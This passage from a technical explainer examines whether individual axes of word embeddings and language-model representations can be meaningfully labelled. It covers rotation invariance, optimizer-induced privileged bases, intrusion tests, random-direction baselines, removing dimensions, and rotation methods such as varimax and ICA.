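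Zobnin did this for the original axes and again after rotating each model to its SVD axes. If two models agree on all the cosines, one is a rotated copy of the other, so SVD should align them. It did so for roughly the first part of the axes. The sets for these axes overlapped far more than those for the original axes, and matched axes had nearly the same rank in both models. The later axes had very similar singular values, which measure how strongly the words spread along each axis. When two values are almost equal, a tiny difference between runs can turn the two axes into mixtures of each other.

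The experiment shows that the original lists differ between runs mainly because the axes are oriented differently in each run. But it used only one language and one pair of models, and lists that are stable across runs may still be hard to interpret.

### A total that no rotation can change

Zobnin also asked which rotation would make the axes most interpretable. He scored axis k by adding up, over all pairs of words i and j, the product of their values on the axis and their dot product:

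interp(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The score is high when words with similar vectors also have similar values on the axis. If we write A for WᵀW, then interp(k) is the k-th diagonal entry of A². The sum over all axes is therefore the trace of A², meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation Q changes W to WQ and A² to QᵀA²Q, but

tr(QᵀA²Q) = tr(A²QQᵀ) = tr(A²)

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The total is the same for every rotation, so one axis can gain only if others lose. SVD gives the first axis as much of the total as possible, then gives the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

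In the six-word example, with the vectors scaled to unit length, the two original axes score 9.04 each. After the 45-degree turn they score 10.23 and 7.85, so the total stays at 18.08. The axis that mixes animals with food has the highest score, which is a reason not to treat this measure as a measure of readability.

The proof doesn't apply to scores based only on top words, because it sums over all pairs of words, and a rotation only redistributes that fixed sum among the axes. If a score uses the top two words on each axis, the rotation also changes which words it compares. On the old axis 1, these are *wolf* and *lion*, with a cosine of 0.995, and on the new one, they are *wolf* and *bread*, with a cosine of 0.198. The score on the other axis doesn't have to rise by the same amount. Intrusion tests also use only a few words from each axis, so a rotation can raise or lower the average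 score.

### Whether training can favour some axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude from this symmetry that for word embeddings "it doesn't make sense to analyze basis directions", meaning the axes. If we apply an invertible matrix to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, we get an identical model with completely different axes.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that something in the model singles out, unlike the arbitrary axes of a dense embedding. Many network layers apply a function such as "replace negative values with zero" to each coordinate separately. Rotating the vector before that step changes the result, so the axes matter there. Even so, a privileged axis may not represent a single concept.

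The argument covers the finished model, but training could still favour some axes if the starting values or the update rule did. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) states that, with Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent is equally likely to follow any path and its rotated copy. Starting values drawn from a fixed range on each axis would break this symmetry slightly, because they fill a cube, which has corners, rather than a ball.

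The update rule matters more. Plain gradient descent moves a vector in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the space, the step rotates with it. Adam and AdaGrad divide each coordinate of the step by the typical size of its past gradients. Suppose the gradients for a word have all been (3, 1). AdaGrad then moves the word's vector roughly along (1, 1). If we had rotated the axes so that the same gradients were (3.16, 0), it would have moved the vector along the gradient. Singh proves that for a loss that depends only on a product like WCᵀ, gradient descent works the same way however the axes are rotated. Adam does so only when the change reorders the axes or flips their signs.

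Mu and colleagues describe word2vec's training as standard stochastic gradient descent, while GloVe uses AdaGrad. The case for arbitrary axes is therefore stronger for word2vec than for GloVe.

Singh measured the effect with pairs of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to add numbers. One model in each pair had its query and key matrices rotated. Both models still computed the same function at the start, because these matrices enter the attention scores only as a product, like W and C. The two stayed the same under gradient descent, apart from rounding error, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. Adam's results therefore depend on the axes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the axes gain meaning.

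The residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, provides more direct evidence. The 2022 paper listed it as another example without a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that it did have one in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 axes in a typical layer sometimes had extremely large values.

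They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If features point in random directions, each coordinate is a sum of many small contributions, so the coordinates of a vector together look like a bell curve. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out a normalization step and found strong evidence against rounding error, which left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.

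Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same small story-writing model with two optimizers. With Adam, its kurtosis exceeded that of a bell curve by more than 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, the excess stayed near zero, although the model needed about 16 times as many training steps to perform equally well. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) used Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, and the kurtosis was again close to 3, the value for a bell curve. Together these experiments make a good case that Adam causes the extreme values.

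However, an axis with extreme values need not correspond to a concept. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether axes agree between 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences, used some to match each axis of one model to the most strongly correlated axis of another, and measured the correlations on others. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

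Individual axes also followed human ratings of words, such as how pleasant a thing is, slightly better than rotated axes did. Both results were far below what the best rotation could achieve. In models saved at successive points in training, the advantage started close to zero and grew, so most of it must have been learned.

De Varda and colleagues left out the embedding layer, so their result applies to contextual vectors, not static ones. For static GloVe vectors, *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021) shows that some axes are the strongest for many more words than others. The component that all the word vectors share could produce this pattern however the axes were rotated, and the study has no rotated copy of the vectors for comparison.

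The 2022 statement is therefore right about the objective and a good rule for word2vec. It is too strong for vectors trained with Adam or AdaGrad, whose axes can carry some information that a random rotation would lose. In the language models that de Varda and colleagues studied, the original axes' advantage over randomly rotated ones was far too small to justify labelling axes without a test.

### Fixed axes can be meaningless too

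A rule can fix the axes of an embedding. SVD, for example, fixes them except for their signs if all the singular values differ. Carrington and colleagues give a similar set of conditions that leaves only one solution. Their conditions require columns at right angles, in a set order and with set signs, but do not involve what words mean.

For the six-word table, SVD gives exactly the 45-degree axes. These axes are unique, but they group *wolf* with *bread*. SVD finds the direction along which the words spread most, which here lies halfway between the animals and the foods. PCA subtracts the averages first but gives the same two axes.

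The same thing happens in real embeddings. *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders* (2021) found that the first SVD axis of GloVe tracks word frequency. Only about a third of the axes in Murphy and colleagues' 300-axis SVD model were clear.

### What singles out a better set of axes

A rule that finds readable axes must use a quantity that rotation changes. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) explains that rotation never changes a penalty on squared values but can change a penalty on absolute values, though reordering the axes does not. In the six-word example, the squares add up to 5.64 before and after rotation. The absolute values add up to 6.0 on the original axes and 8.2 on the new ones, because each word now has two sizeable coordinates where one was nearly enough. The L1 penalty in sparse coding therefore favours some axes over others.

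The shape of the data can also single out axes, unless the words form a perfectly round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same from every direction. Suppose most words are unrelated to a theme and a few are strongly related to it. The values along that theme then pile up near zero, with a long tail. Mixing many such themes produces something closer to a bell curve, for the same reason that rotation brought the kurtosis down to 3. The least Gaussian directions are therefore the best candidates for unmixed themes, and ICA searches for them.

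### Checking an axis by retraining

Anyone who has the training text can test whether an axis is more than an accident of one run:

1. Train the model again with the same settings, a new random seed and the documents in a new order.
2. Compare the nearest neighbours of some words in the two models.
3. Match the axes, using the same vocabulary for both models. Zobnin's method compares sets of top and bottom words. De Varda and colleagues' method compares whole columns, and can be adapted by finding the matches on half the words and measuring the correlations on the other half.
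4. Rotate the second model at random and repeat step 3, preferably several times.
5. For each axis you want to label, read its list beside that of its match.

Step 2 checks that the models give words similar nearest neighbours. In two of Rettenmeier's word2vec runs, 8 of the 10 nearest neighbours of *momentum* were the same. If most neighbours differ, the embedding is unstable, and comparing axes can't isolate the effect of rotation. Using more than one list length helps, because Rettenmeier found that words that looked stable with short neighbour lists did not always look stable with long ones.

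Step 4 is necessary because arbitrary axes also match to some extent. Suppose two 300-axis models are identical apart from a random rotation, and their axes are uncorrelated and have equal spread. Each axis's best match will then have a correlation of about 0.18 on average. This correlation is real, so it will still be there when measured on new words.

If the original axes match no better than the rotated ones, their labels apply only to the run that produced them. A much better match shows that something in the data or the training determines the axis. It doesn't show that the label is right, since the frequency axis of GloVe would probably pass this test.

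Many people use a published embedding file that they can't retrain, and a label can still correctly describe one column of that file. If the top-ranked words on axis 112 are fruits, a program that reads the file will get high values for those words on that axis. But neither the label nor the weight that a classifier gives the axis will carry over to a new version of the embedding. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves that rotating the vectors and the weights of a linear model together leaves every prediction the same. After retraining, an equally accurate classifier may therefore give axis 112 a very different weight.

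## What a convincing list can hide

Even if an axis passes an intrusion test and reappears after retraining, its label can still be wrong. The words at the end of an axis are a tiny, unusual part of the vocabulary, and they may resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the axis.

### Ten words out of 50,000

A top-ten list covers only 0.02% of a 50,000-word vocabulary. Şenel and colleagues found that the values on 255 of their 300 GloVe axes were close enough to a bell curve to pass a test of normality. On such an axis, the top ten words are at least 3.5 standard deviations above the average, while about two-thirds of the vocabulary is within one standard deviation of it. A program that uses the axis mostly receives values from this middle range, and the list doesn't show what those values mean.

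The top-ranked words show less of the axis than short lists taken at several ranks, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 25,000, and at the opposite end. If the top words are fruits and the words around rank 1,000 are about farming and cooking, moderate values are probably meaningful too. If the words around rank 1,000 look random, the label applies only to the top end of the axis.

Sampling doesn't show where the other fruits are. For that, one has to start from the label and look up the words that fit it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this matters with an imaginary unit of an image network that is active only for pets. Someone tries four labels on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

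| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that are active | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Reading the top of a list gives only the first column of numbers, where "pet" and "animal" score equally well. "Pet" ties with the narrower "dog" and "cat" in the next column, so only the Jaccard index identifies the right label.

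Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by checking whether the score falls when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index and two standard measures of classification accuracy. The common shortcut of mixing top examples with a few random ones failed. For a word embedding, the simplest approach to testing the label "fruit" is to take a list of fruits from a reference work, mark every word in the vocabulary as a fruit or not, and correlate the marks with the words' values on the axis.

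When people do the marking, they don't need to mark every input. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which evaluates labels for units of image networks, used importance sampling, which shows raters the more informative inputs more often and corrects the score for this. This cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold and, together with other savings, reduced the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

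### Several concepts on one axis, one concept on several

In the GloVe model of Şenel and colleagues, axis 2 mainly represents the sciences, axis 45 represents housing, rooms and the sciences, and axis 6 weakly represents many categories. Researchers call an axis polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that rotation alone can produce such axes, even if every concept has its own direction at right angles to the others. For example, the 45-degree rotation in the previous section put *wolf* and *bread* at the top of the same axis.

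A short list can hide the fact that a dimension mixes several concepts, because the concept with the most extreme values fills the list. If 30 chemical elements have values around 4 on a dimension and 100 kitchen utensils have values around 3, the top ten words will probably all be elements. Grouping the top 200 words by the similarity of their whole vectors, as Zobnin did with shorter lists, would reveal the utensils as a second group.

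A word that looks out of place may also belong on the list because of another of its senses. Arora and colleagues found that a word's vector is roughly a weighted sum of its senses' vectors, so one sense with a high value on a dimension can put the word near the top. One of the dense-vector lists from Faruqui and colleagues contains *combat*, *guard*, *honor*, *bow*, *trim* and *naval*. Ships have a bow and sailors trim sails, so the list may be more coherent than it looks. But a reader who tries enough senses can connect almost any six words, so this explanation should be tested, for example by checking whether *stern* and *keel* also have high values on that dimension.

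An axis labelled with a concept may contain only part of the information about it. Only a few of the GloVe axes represent mathematics strongly, but information about animals and tools is spread over many. An auditor who finds a "gender" axis and deletes it may leave most of the information about gender in place. The auditor can check this by training a classifier to predict the concept from all the axes, then training it again without the labelled one. If accuracy barely falls, the other axes also contain information about the concept.

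### BERT's neuron 221

A label may also hold only for the text someone searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT's final-layer vectors for whole sentences. Each vector has 768 coordinates, which they call neurons. They sorted sentences by their value on a neuron and read the top ten, much as one makes a top-word list. They did this separately for four corpora with 624,712 sentences in all: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a collection of novels.

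The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of songs, including ones by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences start with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each list has an obvious label, but the labels are unrelated. Across the four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

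Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how often people see such patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted anything that several sentences in a set shared. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random.

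| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

People sometimes see a pattern even in sentences drawn at random. Both annotators did so in only 14% of the random sets, so imagination can't account for the 80% found for neurons. But at least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of them, which is a good reason not to rely on a single reader.

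Comparing neurons with random directions shows whether neurons are special, and in this experiment they weren't. But the samples are small enough that the standard error of the difference between 80% and 82% is about 10 points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for neurons.

This happens partly because the corpora occupy separate regions of the space. A simple linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. Sorting each corpus along the same direction therefore finds different kinds of sentences. Within a region, the few sentences at the extreme tend to resemble each other whatever the direction, as words at the extreme do in a word embedding.

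Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets overlapped by 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small. Differences between annotators also contributed, since the one who saw the most patterns reported nearly three times as many per direction as the one who saw the fewest.

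The 1% of Quora questions that were farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these questions out.

Some neurons did vary with the frequency of the same words across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value, then counted how often common words and punctuation marks occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. Many were words like *can*, *is* and *that*, which few readers would choose as a label after reading ten sentences about songs.

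Static vectors don't depend on the text one searches, so the closest equivalent to searching a different text is changing the vocabulary. That could make the axis of plant and fungus families look like one about relatives.

### Why naming a pattern is easier than finding an intruder

People saw patterns in 82% of random directions, but judges found only 23% of the intruders on raw GloVe axes. The models differ, and sentences can share more properties than single words can, such as their length or the use of quotation marks. The intrusion test is also harder. In the BERT study, a pattern had to cover only three of the ten sentences, and the average pattern for a neuron or random direction covered about seven. A judge in an intrusion test needs nearly all of the genuine words to fit.

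Suppose seven of an axis's top ten words share a theme, and an experimenter draws four of the ten at random and adds an intruder. The chance that all four fit the theme is 35/210, or one in six. In half of the questions, one of the four doesn't fit, and the judge has to guess between that word and the intruder. In most of the rest, two don't fit. A judge who guesses among all the words that don't fit will find the intruder about 52% of the time. If only four of the ten words share the theme, the score falls to about 30%, even though a reader could still point to a pattern. (This assumes that the judge sees no theme when fewer than two words fit, and guesses among all five.)

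So an axis may do badly in an intrusion test even if everyone sees a pattern in its top-ranked words, and GloVe's low intrusion scores don't mean that readers would see no patterns in its lists.

### Opposite answers from image networks

Researchers have also compared random directions in image networks with single units, which are the networks' axes, and two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images with the highest values on single units and on random directions, using AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. For both units and random directions, the top images shared visible features, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting the network. They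 also remarked that rotation makes single coordinates of word vectors unlikely to carry meaning. But their evidence for the image networks is a few rows of pictures judged by eye, with no counts.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that individual units in a layer of AlexNet detected. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each of the layer's 256 units, they marked the regions where the unit's values were in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its marked regions overlapped with the concept's labelled regions by a Jaccard index of more than 0.04. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotation destroyed no information,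 since the next layer could undo it.

The studies can both be right because they tested different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for any resemblance among the top images, as the annotators of BERT's sentences did. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept defined in advance, and their score was also lower if a unit missed places where the concept appeared. But their threshold, a Jaccard index of 0.04, is low. Two regions of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps with the other. Many of the detectors may therefore be poor, but the sharp fall still shows that the original axes were special.

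This result doesn't apply to word2vec or GloVe. AlexNet has a privileged basis because it sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, and the word-embedding methods have no such step. The BERT study is more comparable, because it also found random directions as readable as axes. But its 80% figure can't be used to estimate how many GloVe axes people would find readable, because BERT's vectors represent sentences that cluster by corpus.

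The control also works for embeddings, since the same judges can read lists from an embedding and from a randomly rotated copy of it without knowing which is which.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding is designed to find readable directions, so one would expect its directions to beat random ones easily. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the internal vectors of language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the vector. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one of these parts was random or nearly random.

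GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The features of fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.87 when the decoder's directions had to stay near their random starting points. The two versions were also about equal in a test that edits facts in a model by changing its features (0.72 and 0.73).

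Features kept "near" their starting points could still have moved a long way toward something meaningful. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allowed a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

The control with a random encoder is the most relevant one for someone who reads top-word lists, because the encoder determines which passages activate a feature. Only about 30% of the features in that control scored above 0.7. So some random features are readable, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't show that random encoders do as well as trained ones.

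Shi and colleagues describe other tests in which training makes a clear difference. In one, researchers changed a few features to control which person's name GPT-2 predicts, and autoencoders with a random decoder did much worse than trained ones. In another, researchers looked for features that identify properties of a chess position. The features scored 0.48 on a model trained on chess games and 0.11 on an untrained one.

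Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space with 100 axes. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the true directions. The fourth found 99.9% of them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real data, the fourth kind found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

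Comparison with random directions can also support a claim. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models' personas, sorted features by how they change a model's output. Depending on the layer, it classed 21–26% of real features as having no distinct effect, compared with 69–85% of random directions. None of the random directions produced the effects linked to the model's assistant persona, which are central to the study.

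### Testing an axis with labelled contrasts

Researchers can also start with a property and look for axes that vary with it, instead of sorting words and looking for a theme. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, did this with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They had a language model write 1,000 pairs for each property, plus 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences as a control. They then scored every axis of BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet by how consistently it separated the two sentences of a pair.

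A classifier that used only BERT's four best axes for factuality (whether something *is* or *could be* the case) reached at least 95% of the accuracy it had with all 768. It needed eight axes for polarity (*passed* and *failed*) and 25 for definiteness (*the* and *a*). The best axis for definiteness, number 180, has the highest possible score of 1.0, but most of the classifier's accuracy could still depend on other axes, so calling it "the definiteness axis" may overstate its role. The 25 best axes for negation also predicted polarity with 89.5% accuracy, so the label "negation" may be too narrow for them.

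Accuracy on the control pairs was close to 50%, as it should be. But the study lacks a rotated copy of the vectors for comparison. If replacing *the* with *a* shifts every sentence in roughly the same direction, that shift will affect nearly all axes, and some will show it clearly however the space is rotated. The results show that the information is present, but not that BERT's own axes are the natural way to describe it.

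The same test is easy to run on a static embedding. For grammatical number, a researcher can take pairs such as *cat* and *cats*, use half of them to choose the axes and the other half to measure how well those axes work, and repeat the test on a rotated copy of the embedding.

### Removing axes

Karwa and Singh didn't test whether any task depends on the axes they found, and they suggest removing axes as future work. That experiment would also need a control in which random axes are removed. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identified directions in models of images and text that seemed to carry only noise. Removing them had no effect on image classification, while removing the same number of random directions usually made it worse. Without the second result, a reader couldn't tell whether the noise directions in particular were useless or the models could lose any set of that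 many directions without harm.

Text embeddings can lose many of their dimensions with little effect on performance. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (2025), Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues tested six models on 26 search and classification tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%. One model, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its performance with a tenth of its dimensions.

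A simple sampling argument may explain much of this. If two vectors have 1,024 coordinates and no special orientation relative to the axes, a cosine calculated from a random half of the coordinates will typically be within about 0.03 of the full cosine. With 128 coordinates, the typical error rises to about 0.08. This fits a result in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), where the model E5-large lost about 13 points on classification with only 128 of its 1,024 axes. But other models in that study lost very little, so the number of axes isn't the whole explanation.

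Takeshita and colleagues removed one axis at a time and found that performance often improved. For E5-large, this happened with 430 of the 1,024 axes on the classification tasks, but the changes were tiny, with nearly all scores between 0.7140 and 0.7146. They also found that more than 20% of the axes of another model, MPNet, harmed performance on five of the 13 search datasets. This could be chance, because if every axis had a 40% probability of doing harm on each dataset, independently of the other datasets, about 22% would do harm on exactly five. Stronger evidence comes from removing the harmful axes together, which improved performance for some models and reduced it more slowly than random removal for others.

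The effect of removal also depends on the task. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final vector in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models did almost as well as before on a reading-comprehension test, but Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%.

Removing a single axis may change very little even if its label is right, because other axes carry the same information. A better test is to remove all the axes with that label and measure the effect on a task that should depend on them if the label is right. If the axes represent fruit, removing them should harm decisions about fruit more than decisions about vehicles. It should also harm decisions about fruit more than removing the same number of random axes with similar variance would.

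## How to choose better axes before listing words

The raw axes of a dense embedding are mostly an accident of training, but we can compute new axes from the same vectors and list the top-ranked words on those instead. This loses no information, because we can convert the vectors back.

PCA chooses new axes by how widely the words spread along them, factor-analysis rotation by the pattern of large and small values in the table, and ICA by the shape of the distribution along each axis. Supervised methods start from labelled words.

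### PCA

Zobnin's retraining experiment showed that PCA's leading axes are its most repeatable, but the first axis often reflects word frequency or separates function words from other words.

The later axes rarely make up for this. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted words along PCA axes of various ranks and found that, beyond the first few axes, the words formed a roughly round cloud with nothing distinctive along any axis. In *SCDTour*, the meaning of *graft* shifts from gardening to surgery. The top words on the strongest of 100 PCA axes for the gardening meaning are *conceivable*, *precaution*, *agatha*, *believe* and *alteration*.

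PCA is better than ICA at shortening vectors. On word-similarity tests in *SCDTour*, the full 300-axis GloVe vectors score 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the first 100 PCA axes and 0.46 for 100 ICA axes. PCA is a good choice for compressing an embedding or finding a frequency effect to remove, but its axes are a poor source of labels.

### Rotating towards a simpler table

Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, also leaves the direction of its axes open. Statisticians settle the matter by rotating until the table of values is as simple as possible. A common family of criteria minimises

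(1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ yᵢⱼ² yᵢₖ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₕ≠ᵢ yᵢⱼ² yₕⱼ²

where yᵢⱼ is the value of word i on axis j. The first sum is large when words have sizeable values on several axes at once. The second is large when axes have sizeable values for many words. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With κ = 0 the method is called quartimax, and with κ = 1/n, for n words, it is called varimax.

In the six-word embedding, the first sum is 0.04 on the original axes and 2.64 after the 45-degree rotation. PCA produces the rotated axes, which mix animals with food, and quartimax would rotate them back to the original ones.

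Park, Bak and Oh applied such rotations to word embeddings in 2017. Dufter and Schütze (2019) report in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* that rotated dense vectors did best across a range of interpretability tasks in that study. Yamagiwa and colleagues later included varimax in their distance-ratio test, where it scored 1.26, between PCA (1.13) and ICA (1.57). Three other values of κ gave the same score. The choice of κ hardly matters here because the researchers had first given all the axes equal variance, which makes the second sum almost constant.

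A rotation of the original vectors leaves the cosine between any two words unchanged, so it suits someone who wants more readable axes but can't allow any word's nearest neighbours to change.

### How ICA finds its axes

ICA takes three steps:

1. **Centring.** Subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of words sits around zero.
2. **Whitening.** Apply PCA and divide each new column by its standard deviation. The columns are now uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
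3. **Rotation.** Turn the whitened cloud until the values along each axis look as unlike a bell curve as possible.

After whitening, the words spread equally in every direction, so variance can't favour any set of axes. Only the shape of the cloud is left to go on. FastICA, the usual program, measures how far a column s departs from a bell curve by

( average of log cosh(s) − 0.3746 )²

where 0.3746 is the average that a bell curve would give. For large values, log cosh grows only in proportion to the value, so a few extreme words can't dominate the result.

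Varimax on whitened data is closely related to this method. A rotation doesn't change the length of a word's vector, so it doesn't change (Σⱼ yᵢⱼ²)² either. That quantity is the sum of the fourth powers of the word's coordinates plus the word's share of the first sum in the rotation criterion. Making the first sum smaller therefore makes the total of the fourth powers larger, which is another sign of a non-Gaussian shape. But fourth powers give extreme words a very large influence, which may be why varimax scored lower than ICA.

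Whitening also removes much of the arbitrariness left by training. Word2vec's objective doesn't determine how the word vectors are stretched, and different stretches give PCA different axes. Whitening undoes these stretches, leaving the same vectors up to a rotation, so ICA should find the same axes each time.

However, whitening changes the cosines between words. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe how to avoid this by applying ICA's final rotation to the PCA vectors without rescaling them. This keeps the original cosines, but the resulting columns are no longer the independent ones that ICA is designed to find.

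The sign and order of ICA axes are arbitrary, because log cosh(−s) equals log cosh(s) and reordering the columns doesn't change their total. Axis 17 in one run may be axis 203 in the next, with its poles swapped. Yamagiwa and colleagues put each axis's longer tail at the positive end, then sort the axes by skewness, from most to least lopsided.

Musil and Mareček found that most ICA axes have their strong words on one side. This is because most themes have no opposite. Suppose 1% of the vocabulary is about ships, and an axis gives all those words one value and all other words another. If the axis has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the ship words must be at about 10 and the rest at about −0.1. The positive pole then lists words about ships, while the negative pole lists words that merely aren't about ships, in no meaningful order.

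ICA can't find more components than the embedding has axes, so if an embedding has more themes than axes, some themes won't get their own axis. ICA also needs many iterations. In experiments by Yamagiwa and colleagues, the distance ratio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000.

### Axes shared across languages and models

If ICA finds real themes, separately trained embeddings should have similar ICA axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this with fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They ran ICA separately on 50,000 words from each language, then used bilingual dictionaries to pair the axes on which translated words had the most strongly correlated values.

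The five best-matched axes were about first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. PCA axes matched much worse. But the published charts show only the 100 best-matched of 300 axes, so they don't represent the typical axis.

A translation test gives a better idea of how much the languages share. The program looks up an English word's vector in another language's embedding and succeeds if the nearest word is a correct translation. Here are the success rates, averaged over five languages, before and after a random rotation and stretching of each embedding:

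| Method | Original vectors | After random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best rotation, learned from translation pairs | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA axes, matched | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA axes, matched | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The random changes barely affect ICA, as the argument about whitening predicts. Its 19.5% is far above what guessing among tens of thousands of words would give, so the languages share many axes. But it is also far below 85%, so much of what they have in common doesn't line up axis by axis. Yamagiwa and colleagues call the axes "nearly universal", which overstates these results.

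They also matched fastText's axes with those of BERT. On BERT's axis for ships and the sea, *shore* had a high value in two sentences about coastlines and almost none in one that used the verb *shore up*. This axis matches one in fastText, but it also separates two senses of *shore* that a static embedding like fastText has to combine. Five image models also had similar axes. One image-model axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer, and its match in fastText had high values for *beer*, *bottle* and *wine*.

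### ICA on language models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. FastICA normally stops only when every component has settled, and with a million vectors from each layer of GPT-2, this happened in just 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every vector to unit length beforehand raised the number to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised it to 10. For the most difficult layers, they repeatedly halved the number of components until FastICA succeeded.

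They then drew 50 components at random from each model, leaving out those that had not settled. Expert annotators read the text at the stronger pole of each component, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should and shouldn't activate it. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found no reliable label for 8. A second expert reviewed the 127 labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

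Labelling a high share of components means little by itself, since annotators of BERT's sentences saw patterns in 82% of random directions. Liu and Han didn't have anyone label random directions by the same procedure. The new sentences are better evidence because they test a prediction. For a component labelled "gaming language", advice about when to fight a dragon scored 21.5, while a sentence of the same form about waiting for dinner guests scored 0.2. Few random directions would probably pass such a test.

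Liu and Han also found that the least Gaussian components tend to depend on the least context (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). A component that responds to a single word has a few extreme values and a list that is easy to interpret, while one that responds to a long passage has less extreme values and its top words may not reveal the pattern. Reading only the most non-Gaussian axes therefore favours simple patterns.

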